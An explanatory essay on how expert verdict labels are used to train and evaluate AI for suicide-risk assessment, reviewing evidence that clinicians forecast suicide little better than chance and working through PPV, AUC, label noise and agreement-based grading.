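# Overseeing AI where experts predict little better than chance

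## How expert judgement is used to oversee AI, and when it fails

Developers of an AI system need a way to tell whether its answers are right. A program can check answers in arithmetic or chess. In medicine, law and many other fields, developers usually ask a human expert to judge a case and record the judgement, such as "high risk" or "unsafe answer", as the correct answer for training or grading an AI. This recorded judgement is called a verdict label. The method can be no better than the experts. Experts forecast poorly in some fields, suicide risk above all, and in those fields an AI's agreement with an expert shows little about whether the AI is right.

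A psychiatrist can check a chatbot's ratings of suicide risk, for example whether it was right to rate the risk as high when a user said they had pills at home and had chosen a night. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) did something similar in *Beyond the Flag* with 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. One psychiatrist sorted every post into four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt or imminent danger. They then scored moderation tools and language models by how well they reproduced his levels. The most accurate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched him on 59% of the posts.

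The study had no information on what happened to the people who wrote the posts, so the 59% does not measure how well suicide was predicted. If psychiatrists forecast suicide only a little better than chance, a model that agreed with this psychiatrist on every post would forecast no better than he does. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a method with a higher score is "closer to that clinician, which is not the same as being more correct".

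### Where verdict labels enter

Developers use verdict labels both to train a system and to evaluate it. In fine-tuning, they further train a model that already writes fluently, using chosen examples such as answers that clinicians wrote, until it imitates them. They can also use expert judgement less directly, through a reward model. Experts rate the chatbot's answers, the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The experts' opinions then shape conversations that no expert reads, so it matters a good deal who the experts are. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) note in *Position* that the team that aligned a GPT-3 model with human preferences employed 40 contractors, and that the team itself warned that these contractors did not represent the people whom the model would affect.

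According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 clinicians contributed to the company's work on mental health, some by writing ideal responses and some by rating the safety of the model's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 answers and found that the new GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o. They judged only the text of the answers, so their review doesn't show what happened to the users.

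That review was a safety test. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with stored answers, like the 516 posts. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues built another in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025), using 100 chat histories from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. They graded a language model against the majority vote of four of the service's counsellors. Verdicts also come from case review in a live product. In the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), automated systems flag a possible self-harm concern, and a small team of trained people then decides, ideally within an hour, whether to alert a friend or relative the user has nominated. Each decision affects somebody immediately and, if the company stores it, is also a verdict label on the automated flag.

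Scoring an AI tool against experts' judgements can mislead even where a better standard exists. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, followed managers at a health care organisation as they tried out five AI tools. One, for breast cancer, had made headlines by outperforming every expert in a study. The study took its "correct" answers from a panel of radiologists who judged each case from a single mammogram, so the tool had only agreed with the panel more closely than any of the experts did. That is a much weaker result than finding more cancers. A biopsy can at least show who was right about breast cancer, whereas no test at the time of a suicide risk assessment can show who will attempt suicide.

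### Predicting an outcome and judging a response

The psychiatrist's mark could answer either of two questions, which people easily confuse. "Will this person attempt suicide?" is about an outcome, meaning what later happens, such as a recorded suicide attempt within 90 days. "Was this a good response?" is about conduct, given the information the chatbot had. A chatbot may respond well, by asking about the pills, giving a crisis line and urging the person to call a friend, and the person may still attempt suicide the next day. A chatbot that brushes the message aside has responded badly even if the person is fine by morning.

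The law makes a similar distinction for clinicians. According to *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026), the legal standard does not typically require them to predict suicide, only to "assess carefully and act reasonably on what was knowable at the time".

Poor forecasting is a strong reason to doubt an expert's predictions about what will happen to people, but a much weaker reason to doubt their judgement of how an AI should respond. A psychiatrist who cannot tell which of a hundred patients will attempt suicide may still know that a chatbot should never explain which dose is lethal. Some doubt remains because whether a kind of response is good depends partly on whether it helps people, which can only be learned from outcomes.

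In practice, labels often blur the difference between forecasting an outcome and judging what response is needed. Krishnan and colleagues measure "suicide risk", but their levels correspond to actions, from safety planning and follow-up for passive thoughts of death to emergency care for an attempt. They describe the label as a proxy for how intense a response the post warrants. The psychiatrist's rating deserves some weight as a judgement about the response, but very little as a forecast.

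### Three sources of weak labels

An expert's label can be weak because the outcome depends largely on chance, because the expert lacks or misuses available information, or because experts disagree about what is good. The remedy depends on which of these problems is present.

Large, Galletly and colleagues (2017), in *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment*, argue that suicide is hard to predict mostly because of chance. They distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from random events, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. No examination today can show whether a teenager who smokes will develop cancer decades later, but a biopsy can show whether the same smoker, coughing up blood in middle age, has a tumour. They think suicide mostly resembles the teenager's case. Their evidence is a meta-analysis of 37 studies that combined several risk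 factors to predict suicide. Models with ten or more factors predicted about as well as models with two, although more factors should have helped if the obstacle were missing knowledge.

When an outcome depends mostly on chance, a more senior psychiatrist or a larger panel will not produce a better label. Developers can ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, or stop grading on the forecast.

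The inference from those 37 studies is not conclusive. Ten facts from a routine interview may carry little more information than two, and Teismann and colleagues report that roughly 50% to 60% of suicidal people do not disclose their thoughts to others. When nobody has collected the relevant information, the data cannot show whether an outcome was predictable or due to chance. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, give a reason to think that some of the uncertainty comes from missing information. They studied 1,818 psychiatric patients in a Boston emergency department. Given one patient who attempted suicide within six months and one who did not, the clinicians' assessments ranked the pair correctly 60% of the time. A statistical model that used a patient questionnaire and health records did so 79% of the time.

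The clinicians could have opened the same records. Nock and colleagues suspect that nobody can take in a complex medical history that precisely, especially not in a busy emergency department, and that some patients tell a tablet what they would not tell a doctor. The remedy here is to collect the missing facts and, if people combine them badly, to use a statistical rule to combine them.

Experts can also disagree about what is good. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. One psychiatrist may want the chatbot to press for emergency services early, while a colleague fears that this will end the conversation. More facts might narrow their disagreement, but won't resolve it if they weigh safety and autonomy differently. Högberg and colleagues criticise treating an expert as an "oracle" or a neutral "sensor", and point out that some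 variation between labellers reflects real differences of opinion or several acceptable answers. A majority vote hides this variation, so developers would do better to keep the spread of ratings, or to write down whose standard applies and why.

Choices of this sort also become invisible to people who later use the data. Högberg and colleagues cite a well-known dataset of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous. Its makers classed species of unknown edibility as poisonous and did not record which ones. That was a sensible precaution for anyone picking mushrooms, but it put guesses into the data as facts. A psychiatrist who labels doubtful cases "high risk" adds guesses to a training set in the same way.

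### Measures of accuracy

A single invented example illustrates how to calculate most of the measures that matter here. Of a chatbot's 10,100 users, 100 attempt suicide within 90 days. The base rate, the share of a population in which the outcome occurs over a stated period, is just under 1%. A tool flags 80 of those 100 people, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome whom it flags, is 80%. It also flags 800 of the other 10,000, so its specificity, the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, is 92%.

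The person who has to act on a flag wants a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV): the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. The tool raised 880 flags and 80 were right, which makes 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same result without counting heads. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a suicide attempt are 100 to 10,000, or 1 to 100. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.80 / 0.08 = 10. A flag therefore multiplies the odds by ten, to 1 to 10. One flagged person in eleven goes on to attempt suicide, which is again 9%.

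Current tools reach a likelihood ratio of about ten at best. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies and found ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. It also gathered published one-year base rates for six situations. The right-hand column of the table below applies a ratio of ten to each rate.

| Outcome and population | Base rate | PPV |
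|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 5% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after discharge for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after psychiatric discharge | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after discharge for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The tool is equally good in every row. Even an almost perfect test has a low PPV when the outcome is rare. Teismann and colleagues cite a calculation in which a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, given to the whole US population, has a PPV of 1.3%. Shorter periods lower the PPV further, because fewer people have the outcome in a week than in a year. A chatbot talking to someone in crisis has to judge the risk for that night. For discharged psychiatric patients, Teismann and colleagues estimate about 77 false alarms per correct prediction of suicide over a year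 and about 660 over a week.

Developers more often advertise the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random person with the outcome was ranked above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The 60% and 79% from the Boston study are AUCs of 0.60 and 0.79. Because each comparison uses one person from each group, the base rate doesn't affect the AUC, and a tool with a good AUC can still have a very low PPV.

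Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, show that models with nearly the same AUC can have very different PPVs. They trained a model on Maryland hospital records with equal numbers of suicides and living patients, then tested it on data in which about 1 patient in 436 had died by suicide. The AUC was 0.90 and the sensitivity 79%, but the PPV was 1.4%, or about 70 false alarms for every correct flag. When they trained on the full, unbalanced data instead, the PPV rose to 71% and the sensitivity fell to 14%, but the AUC was 0.91, so a buyer who saw only the AUC could not have told the two models apart.

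Both models flagged anyone whose estimated probability of suicide exceeded 50%. Training on equal numbers of people with and without the outcome inflates these estimates, which pushes many more people over that threshold. The inflated estimates are poorly calibrated, meaning they do not match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% probability go on to have the outcome. The AUC cannot reveal this problem because it measures only how well a model ranks people, and halving every probability does not change the ranking.

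How high a PPV needs to be depends on what follows a flag. Among the patients whom Nock and colleagues' model placed in roughly the top quarter for risk, 31% attempted suicide within a month, against 13% of all patients. They consider this good enough to guide intensive treatment, while Spittal and colleagues conclude that machine learning is too inaccurate for that purpose. They differ partly because the base rate in Nock's study was unusually high and included attempts that patients reported themselves. Even a PPV of 31% is weak justification for confining someone to a locked ward, though it is ample for a phone call.

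Inter-rater reliability can be measured without knowing outcomes. It is the extent to which independent raters give the same case the same rating, corrected for chance, and studies often report it as kappa or as an intraclass correlation (ICC). For example, if each of OpenAI's clinicians had called half the answers desirable at random, they would still have agreed 50% of the time. Agreement of 74% would then be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, a kappa of 0.48.

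Experts can agree on a label and still be wrong. In the Reddit study, two more psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts, and agreement between the raters (kappa) was 0.94 to 0.96. This is good evidence that the written levels are clear, but all three doctors worked at the same hospital and could share the same mistakes. At krisenchat, the four raters agreed well on who was at low risk (0.91 on a similar scale) but much less on who was at high risk (0.63), where a label would matter most.

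Sensitivity, specificity and AUC change meaning when a study uses raters' verdicts as labels instead of outcomes. In one setting, the model that Thomas and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 62% for high risk, meaning that it identified 62% of the young people whom the raters called high risk. This figure doesn't measure how many of them later came to harm.

### Three alternatives

Outcome-based evaluation scores an AI's predictions or decisions against later outcomes instead of expert opinion. Evaluators can also compare the AI with an actuarial tool, a fixed statistical rule or model, fitted to past outcomes, that estimates risk from recorded facts about a case. Or they can set forecasts aside and check conduct against a process standard. Such a standard specifies what must be done in a case, such as asking about access to pills, and a reviewer can verify that it was met without knowing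 how the case will end.

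## How well clinicians predict suicide

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis of 365 studies from the previous 50 years that followed people over time to predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The studies gave 3,428 measurements of how closely a risk factor, such as depression or an earlier attempt, was associated with later suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved in 50 years. People who say that experts predict suicide barely better than chance often have this meta-analysis in mind, but it tested no experts.

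The studies rarely looked at several risk factors together, although press reports presented the result as a finding about experts. A risk factor is a single fact about a person, while a clinician who interviews a patient weighs dozens of facts and might predict much better than any one of them, or worse. In *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, Woodford, Spittal and colleagues (2019) point out that none of seven recent reviews of suicide prediction, including the review discussed here, covered studies of clinicians' unaided forecasts. They then reviewed those studies themselves.

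### Forecasts after a hospital visit

Woodford and colleagues found eight sets of predictions, totalling 22,499 predictions. Five of the sets came from British emergency departments. Staff had labelled patients high or low risk using their own judgement, without a scoring form. Researchers looked for later suicide attempts or self-harm over periods from one month to two years. Self-harm here means poisoning or injuring oneself for any purpose. It is easier to predict than suicide because it is much more common.

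Pooled across the eight sets, the clinicians' sensitivity was 31% and their specificity 85%. They had given a "low risk" label to nearly 70% of the people who went on to harm themselves. The average of sensitivity and specificity, known as balanced accuracy, is 58%, and a coin toss would score 50%. A "high risk" label has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 (0.31 / 0.15), so it roughly doubles the odds of self-harm.

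A rare event is still unlikely after its odds double. Where 16% of patients will harm themselves again, a likelihood ratio of 2.1 gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 28%. For suicide in the year after psychiatric discharge, which has a base rate of 0.5%, the same ratio gives a PPV of about 1%. The 1% figure assumes that clinicians predict suicide as well as self-harm, which these studies can't confirm.

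Even these figures slightly overstate clinicians' accuracy. Woodford and colleagues observed a PPV of 22% in a population where about 14% harmed themselves, and they report a likelihood ratio of 1.67. They got this lower ratio by adding all the predictions together. More than a third of the predictions came from one British study that counted moderate risk as high, and so put two-thirds of its cases in the high-risk group. The pooled sensitivity and specificity weight the studies more evenly, which gives more influence to two American studies with ratios above four. One of those was based on only seven high-risk labels, and the other was a thesis about veterans. The remaining six ratios are between 1.4 and 1.8.

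More specialised staff did not do noticeably better. In one British study, emergency department staff called 20% of patients high risk, with a PPV of 21%, while mental health professionals called about 11% high risk, with a PPV of 20%. In another, mental health nurses had a PPV of 25% and trainee psychiatrists 23%. Psychiatrists at an Australian hospital for adolescents also had a PPV of 25%, and 17% of all patients there harmed themselves within a month. These groups did not all see the same patients, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect that a developer could get much better forecasts by hiring more senior labellers.

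The "low risk" label was hardly more informative. Of the patients who received it, 89% did not harm themselves again, compared with about 86% of all patients, so a clinician who called everyone low risk would have been right almost as often.

### Outpatients, wards and emergency departments

Clinicians do better in some places than in others. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises a far larger study, led by Kate Bentley, Chris Kennedy and Taylor Burke at 12 hospitals of the American group Mass General Brigham. It covered 812,114 assessments of 89,957 patients by 2,577 clinicians between 2019 and 2023. The clinicians followed a structured interview about suicidal thoughts, plans, intent and past behaviour, as well as risk and protective factors, then rated overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers counted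 an attempt if the patient visited an emergency department within 90 days and the record included a code for a suicide attempt.

They also built a machine-learning model that used only the 87 items the clinicians had filled in during these assessments.

| Place of assessment | Attempts within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' ratings | AUC of model using their 87 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
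| Inpatient ward | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The emergency department result is close to chance, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.64. It also agrees well with the older evidence. The 58% from Woodford and colleagues corresponds to an AUC of 0.58, because the AUC of a two-level rating equals its balanced accuracy.

Clinicians' predictions were better for outpatients, with an AUC of 0.77. A likely reason is the mix of patients. An outpatient clinic assesses many people who have no thought of suicide and a few who are in serious trouble, and the two groups are fairly easy to tell apart. In an emergency department, many of the patients assessed for suicide risk have the obvious warning signs, so those signs don't distinguish them. Outpatient clinicians may also have known their patients for months. The published figures don't show how much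 each factor contributes.

Clinicians rank patients best among outpatients, where the ranking is least useful because attempts are rare. Only about 1 outpatient in 830 had a recorded attempt within 90 days, so even a rating with a likelihood ratio of ten, which is as good as current statistical tools get, would have a PPV of 1.2%. The same ratio would give a PPV of 20% in the emergency department, where the clinicians' ratings were weakest.

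### What clinicians know and how they combine it

The model in the right-hand column used only what the clinicians had written down. In the emergency department, it ranked 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 60% for the clinicians' overall ratings. The clinicians had therefore gathered a good deal of useful information in their interviews, but lost much of it when they turned it into a single rating.

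This gap may overstate the clinicians' failure for two reasons. First, a four-level scale is coarse. If two patients are both rated "low", the rating cannot rank them, and the AUC scores the pair the same as a random guess. Second, the clinicians had a slightly different task from the model. The researchers fitted the model only to recorded attempts, whereas a clinician who writes "high" is also explaining why the patient needs a bed or a follow-up call.

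But the coarse scale can't be the whole explanation. In their Boston emergency department study, Nock and colleagues asked clinicians for a probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. They then fitted a model to everything on the clinician's form, including how confident the clinician felt and whether the patient had recently had suicidal thoughts. Even this model's AUC was only 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six.

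The researchers compared the clinicians' assessments with two other sources of information. Health records gave an AUC of 0.71 at one month and 0.65 at six. The patients' own answers to a questionnaire, which took about 25 minutes on a tablet, gave 0.76 and 0.77. Adding the clinician's assessment to the health records raised the one-month figure from 0.71 to 0.75, so the clinicians seem to have noticed things that the records did not contain. Adding it to the questionnaire raised the AUC by only 0.01 at one month and did not raise it at six. Each figure has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.05, so the smaller differences could be noise, but the clinicians apparently knew little of predictive value that wasn't already in the patients' answers.

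Twenty of the questions, combined with the records, predicted almost as well as the full set. The most influential items included a suicide plan or attempt in the past year and the number of weeks in which the patient had had a plan. A clinician would ask about most of these. Another was whether the patient had left the questions about emotional experiences blank, and a clinician probably couldn't learn how much weight to give this.

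The model was also good at identifying people at lower risk. The half of patients with the lowest scores accounted for only about 6% of the attempts within a month. The "low risk" label in the British studies did not identify lower-risk patients nearly as well.

### Why experience does not correct the forecasts

Doctors improve at many things through practice, but a psychiatrist with 20 years' experience can be expected to have learned who is in danger of suicide only if two conditions hold. The situation must offer cues that reliably go with the outcome, and the psychiatrist must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, had long disagreed about expert intuition but agreed on these conditions in *Conditions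 for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes recognize an infection in a baby before a blood test detects it, an example Klein's side of the argument often cited. These nurses see many infections and get the test results soon afterwards. Clinicians who assess suicide risk see very few suicides and rarely get prompt feedback on their assessments.

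Suicide attempts are rare, so clinicians have few to learn from. The clinicians at Mass General Brigham made an average of about 315 assessments each over three and a half years. If all of these had been with outpatients, a typical clinician would have had 0.4 recorded attempts within 90 days. If all had been in an emergency department, the number would have been seven or eight, among about 300 patients who made no recorded attempt.

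The clinician would probably not hear about most of those seven or eight. A patient who leaves the emergency department may attempt suicide months later, go to another hospital or tell nobody. The feedback that clinicians do get makes their judgment look better than it is, because most patients sent home as "low risk" come to no harm, whatever the doctor's skill.

Treatment makes it even harder for clinicians to learn whether their predictions were right. In Boston, the clinicians often recommended admission for the patients they rated as high risk. If an admitted patient is alive and well a month later, the admission may have prevented an attempt, or the patient might not have made one anyway. The clinician cannot tell which, and can count the case as a success either way.

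Treatment may also make the studies underrate clinicians, since some of their "false alarms" may have been correct warnings that led to effective help. Woodford and colleagues concluded that this effect was too small to account for the poor predictions, because the most effective therapy they knew of lowered repeat self-harm by only about ten percentage points, and many patients never attend the aftercare that hospitals arrange. Nock and colleagues also expect only a slight bias, because hospital admission may not do much to prevent suicide. Treatment therefore better explains why clinicians don't learn than why they score badly.

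### Chance or missing information

More feedback would improve clinicians' predictions only if there were reliable cues to suicide that they could learn. Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition is that such cues exist. Large and colleagues deny that this condition holds for suicide, because they attribute suicide mostly to chance.

Suicidal thoughts, the cue that clinicians trust most, predict suicide only weakly. In one meta-analysis, people with a history of suicidal or self-injuring thoughts and behaviour had about 1.5 times the odds of dying by suicide, and about twice the odds of attempting it, as people without one. In another, of patients with depression and other mood disorders, suicidal thoughts had no statistically clear connection with suicide. Combining risk factors improves prediction somewhat. Across the 37 studies that Large and colleagues pooled, patients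 classed as high-risk by a combination of factors had 4.8 times the odds of suicide of other patients. But some single factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, have odds ratios of about four.

Over an average of five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients and 1% of the others died by suicide, but the others still accounted for 44% of the deaths. The paper divides the 5.5% by the number of weeks in five years to estimate that a high-risk patient has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of dying by suicide in the coming week. If a newly discovered warning sign raised this risk tenfold, hospitals would still have to strictly supervise almost 500 people for a week to prevent one death, even if supervision always worked.

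The risk changes from week to week, so the division gives only an average. Woodford and colleagues cite a study of patients who had left psychiatric hospitals. A third of the self-harm episodes that brought them back to hospital within a year occurred in the first month, four times as many as an even spread would produce. A five-year average hides such peaks, which are when a forecast would be useful.

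Large and colleagues list the course of the illness, impulsive decisions and the patient's future circumstances as sources of randomness. But an event that is a matter of chance at one interview may be easy to discover at a later one. A clinician who assesses a patient in January cannot know that he will lose his job in March and stop sleeping, but by March the patient could tell someone who asked.

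The two Boston-area studies also count against the claim that knowing more hardly helps. In both, a richer set of facts, properly combined, raised the AUC by 0.10 or more. But both studies predicted attempts, while Large and colleagues were writing about deaths. Deaths are much rarer, and whether an attempt is fatal may depend partly on luck.

### A week's warning from phone surveys

Questioning people repeatedly is the obvious way to find out how much of the uncertainty is due to chance, and Matthew Nock's laboratory at Harvard has now tried it on a large scale. According to Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026), the researchers recruited more than 600 people at high risk. They were either adults who had received psychiatric treatment in an emergency department or 12- to 19-year-olds who had been inpatients because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour.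 After they went home, an app offered them six short surveys a day for three months, then one a day for another three.

Each survey had 20 questions, answered on a sliding scale from 0 to 10. Three were about suicidal urges, intent and the ability to resist, and 17 were about moods such as feeling trapped, hopeless or agitated. Participants completed more than 77,000 surveys. The researchers also used data on how people responded, such as how long they took to open a survey after the prompt. Agitation was a much stronger warning sign than depression, and each extra point of agitation raised the likelihood of an attempt by 11%.

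The model predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened, and 87% of "suicide-related events", which include hospital admissions to prevent an attempt.

Both figures are sensitivities. Harvard FAS gives no false-alarm rate or PPV, and sensitivity means little without them, since a model that flagged every participant every week would catch every attempt. Suppose that 1% of participants attempt suicide in a given week, slightly above the weekly average among the Boston emergency patients over six months. If the model wrongly flags 10% of the others, its PPV is about 7%, or 13 false alarms for each correct one. If it wrongly flags 30%, its PPV is 2.5%, or about 40 false alarms for each correct one. The lower false-alarm rate might be good enough to justify a phone call to each flagged participant, but the higher rate would soon exhaust a clinic's staff.

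The researchers also intervened when an alert showed that a participant had reported high suicidal intent. *Intervening on High-Risk Responses During Ecological Momentary Assessment of Suicidal Thoughts* (Bentley, Millner and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure at what is evidently an earlier stage of the same project. The grant and design are the same, and 434 people had enrolled by 2022. If a participant rated their intention to kill themselves that day at 8 or more out of 10, the app displayed a message and their personal safety plan. A psychologist then telephoned them, on average after three hours. In rare cases of imminent danger, the team called emergency services.

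This affects the results in several ways, not all in the same direction. If a call prevented an attempt, the model's correct warning would be counted as a false alarm. After seeing the message, participants also lowered 22% of the initial high ratings to below 8 before submitting the survey (43% among adolescents and 10% among adults). The most common new rating was 7, just under the threshold. Some participants may have been trying to avoid the phone call, and if so, a model trained on their answers would be using ratings that understate their risk.

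The admissions raise the opposite worry, because a high rating could lead to a call and the call to an admission, which would then count as an event the model had predicted. How often this happened is unknown, but the possibility makes the 75% for attempts more trustworthy than the 87%.

Repeated questioning also depends on people answering. Participants in the study by Bentley and colleagues completed 29% of the surveys, and on an average day fewer than half of them completed any. The 2026 model could get some information from slow responses, but a clinic that relied on such a system would often have no recent answers from the patients it was most worried about.

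The study weakens the argument from chance but doesn't refute it. If the false-alarm rate is moderate, much of what looks like luck on the day a patient leaves hospital could be predicted from what the patient reports a few days before an attempt. If the rate is high, the model may mainly be identifying very unwell people, who clinicians already knew were often in danger. Either way, the model gave no warning before a quarter of the attempts.

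### How far "barely better than chance" is true

"Little better than chance" is a fair description of a clinician's overall rating in an emergency department, and it slightly understates the accuracy of one on a ward. Ratings matter most in these settings because they influence who gets a bed and who goes home. For outpatients, the phrase is wrong about how well clinicians rank patients. It is still a reasonable warning about any single "high risk" label, which will nearly always be a false alarm because attempts are so rare.

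Shortening the time span is not enough by itself to make prediction accurate. The average study that Franklin and colleagues collected lasted nearly ten years, and a fact about someone today may be a poor guide to the next decade. The Boston clinicians were somewhat better at one month than at six. In *Predicting Imminent Suicidal Thoughts and Nonfatal Attempts*, Ribeiro, Huang and colleagues (2019) followed 1,021 people at high risk and checked on them after 3, 14 and 28 days, with more than 90% responding each time. According to MSRC's *Short-Term Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, many single risk factors still predicted poorly over those few weeks, and may need to be combined to be of much use.

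Information makes the largest difference. What clinicians can learn in one interview depends on what the patient remembers and is willing to say, and suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* (2025) compared what adolescents reported at the time with what they later recalled, and found that they tended to leave out thoughts that had been infrequent or less intense. A psychiatrist who asks on Friday how the week has been may therefore hear nothing about a bad hour on Tuesday. The psychiatrist's rating is even weaker evidence, because it also leaves out much of what the patient did say.

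## What near-chance labels do to training and grading

Suppose a developer pays emergency clinicians to label 10,000 patient histories "high risk" or "low risk", then uses the labels to train an AI and later to grade it. Half of the patients went on to harm themselves. If these clinicians forecast as well as the clinicians in the studies Woodford and colleagues pooled, they will label about 58% of the histories correctly. The labels' usefulness depends heavily on the pattern of the mistakes, and training can still work despite some mistakes that would make a grade useless.

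### Random errors in training

Errors are random here if nothing in a patient's history makes a wrong label more or less likely. The error rate, η (eta), is 0.42 for these clinicians. Suppose 60% of the patients who will harm themselves sleep badly, compared with 40% of the others. If the labels are the true outcomes, the training data show a gap of 20 percentage points that a model can use.

With the clinicians' labels, the gap shrinks to 3.2 points, or 16% of its true size. Their "high risk" group consists of 58% people who will harm themselves and 42% who won't, so 51.6% of the group sleep badly. In the "low risk" group the proportions are reversed, and 48.4% sleep badly. In general, random errors at rate η in a balanced set multiply every such gap by 1 − 2η.

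A small gap is easy to confuse with chance variation, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. To make up for the weaker signal, the developer therefore needs more labels by a factor of:

1 / (1 − 2η)²

At 58% accuracy this is 1 / 0.16², or about 39. For the gap in sleep to be three times its standard error, the developer needs about 220 true outcomes or about 8,800 of the clinicians' labels.

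That is expensive but possible, and the trained model can be more accurate than the people who labelled its data. Random errors push the model's probabilities towards 50% without changing their order. If a patient's true probability of self-harm is p, a model fitted to enough of these labels will estimate 0.42 + 0.16p. It will give 56% to a patient whose true risk is 90%, and 44% to one whose true risk is 10%. These estimates are badly calibrated, but a developer who knows the error rate can correct them by solving for p.

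Rare outcomes make the labels much less informative. If only 1% of patients will harm themselves, and clinicians have the pooled sensitivity of 31% and specificity of 85%, about 98% of the patients they label "high risk" will be false alarms. To detect a weak risk factor, the developer then needs about 500 times as many patients with clinicians' labels as it would need with true outcomes.

Collecting more labels won't remove a bias that the clinicians share. Suppose they all call a patient "low risk" if the patient denies suicidal thoughts. Denial then predicts the label very well, even if it predicts self-harm poorly. A model that fits these labels will also rate patients who deny suicidal thoughts as low risk, and more labels will only make it match the clinicians more closely.

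Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a model that learned its labellers' conventions. The data set, GoEmotions, contains 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with 28 emotion categories. The researchers accepted a tag if at least two annotators chose it. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", and the rule left "approval" as the only correct answer, although three of the five had not chosen it. A language model trained on the accepted tags matched them better than 87% of the annotators did. It did poorly on other collections of emotion labels until the researchers trained it further on each one. Kucharski concludes that at best the model had learned the rule for combining the annotators' opinions.

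### How agreement can reverse a ranking

A headline about GoEmotions could truthfully have announced that an AI beat most humans at recognising emotions, as long as nobody asked what counted as recognising them. The same problem arises whenever a developer grades an AI by its agreement with experts. With two possible answers, the AI and the expert agree if both are right or both are wrong. Let a be the AI's accuracy and e the expert's. If they make their errors independently:

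agreement = ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)

For an expert who is right 58% of the time, this agreement rate is 0.42 + 0.16a, where a is the AI's accuracy. An AI that tosses a coin agrees with the expert on 50% of cases and a perfect AI on 58%, so agreement rises by only eight percentage points as the AI goes from chance to perfect accuracy.

An AI that copies the experts can do far better. The table compares four imaginary systems on a balanced set of cases. The copier gives the experts' answer 95% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise.

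| AI system | Correct answers | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Copies the experts | 57% | 95% |
| Makes a few errors of its own | 90% | 56% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 58% |

A developer who chooses systems by agreement with expert labels will pick the copier, which is hardly better than guessing, over a system that is never wrong. Training for agreement makes this worse by pushing every candidate towards copying. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because it only confirms that the copier scores 95% and the perfect system 58%.

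If neither AI shares the experts' errors, agreement with the experts ranks the two correctly, but it requires many cases. To separate the perfect system from the one that is 90% accurate by two standard errors, the developer needs about 1,600 cases with expert labels, compared with about 40 cases with known outcomes. A developer who knows that the experts are right 58% of the time can also convert agreement into accuracy by subtracting 0.42 and dividing by 0.16. The division multiplies any sampling error by about six, so agreement measured to within three points gives accuracy only to within 19 points.

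These calculations assume that experts err equally often in both directions. The pooled clinicians erred more often towards "low risk", and would give that label to 77% of patients in a balanced set. An AI that always answered "low risk" would therefore agree with them on 77% of cases, which is more often than an AI that was always correct.

### Adding more experts

Combining the judgments of more experts can make weak labels more accurate if the experts' errors are independent. When each expert is right 58% of the time, the majority of five is right about 65% of the time, the majority of 25 about 79%, and the majority of 100 about 95%. Hiring 100 psychiatrists per patient would be expensive, but a developer might pay for it on a small test set.

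Independence is a great deal to ask of people who trained in the same profession and are reading the same notes. If the patient hid a plan from the interviewer, the notes don't mention it, and all hundred readers will miss it. When the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ (rho), a panel of n experts is worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, ten experts are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred to 4.8. No panel is equivalent to more than five, so the majority is right about 65% of the time at best.

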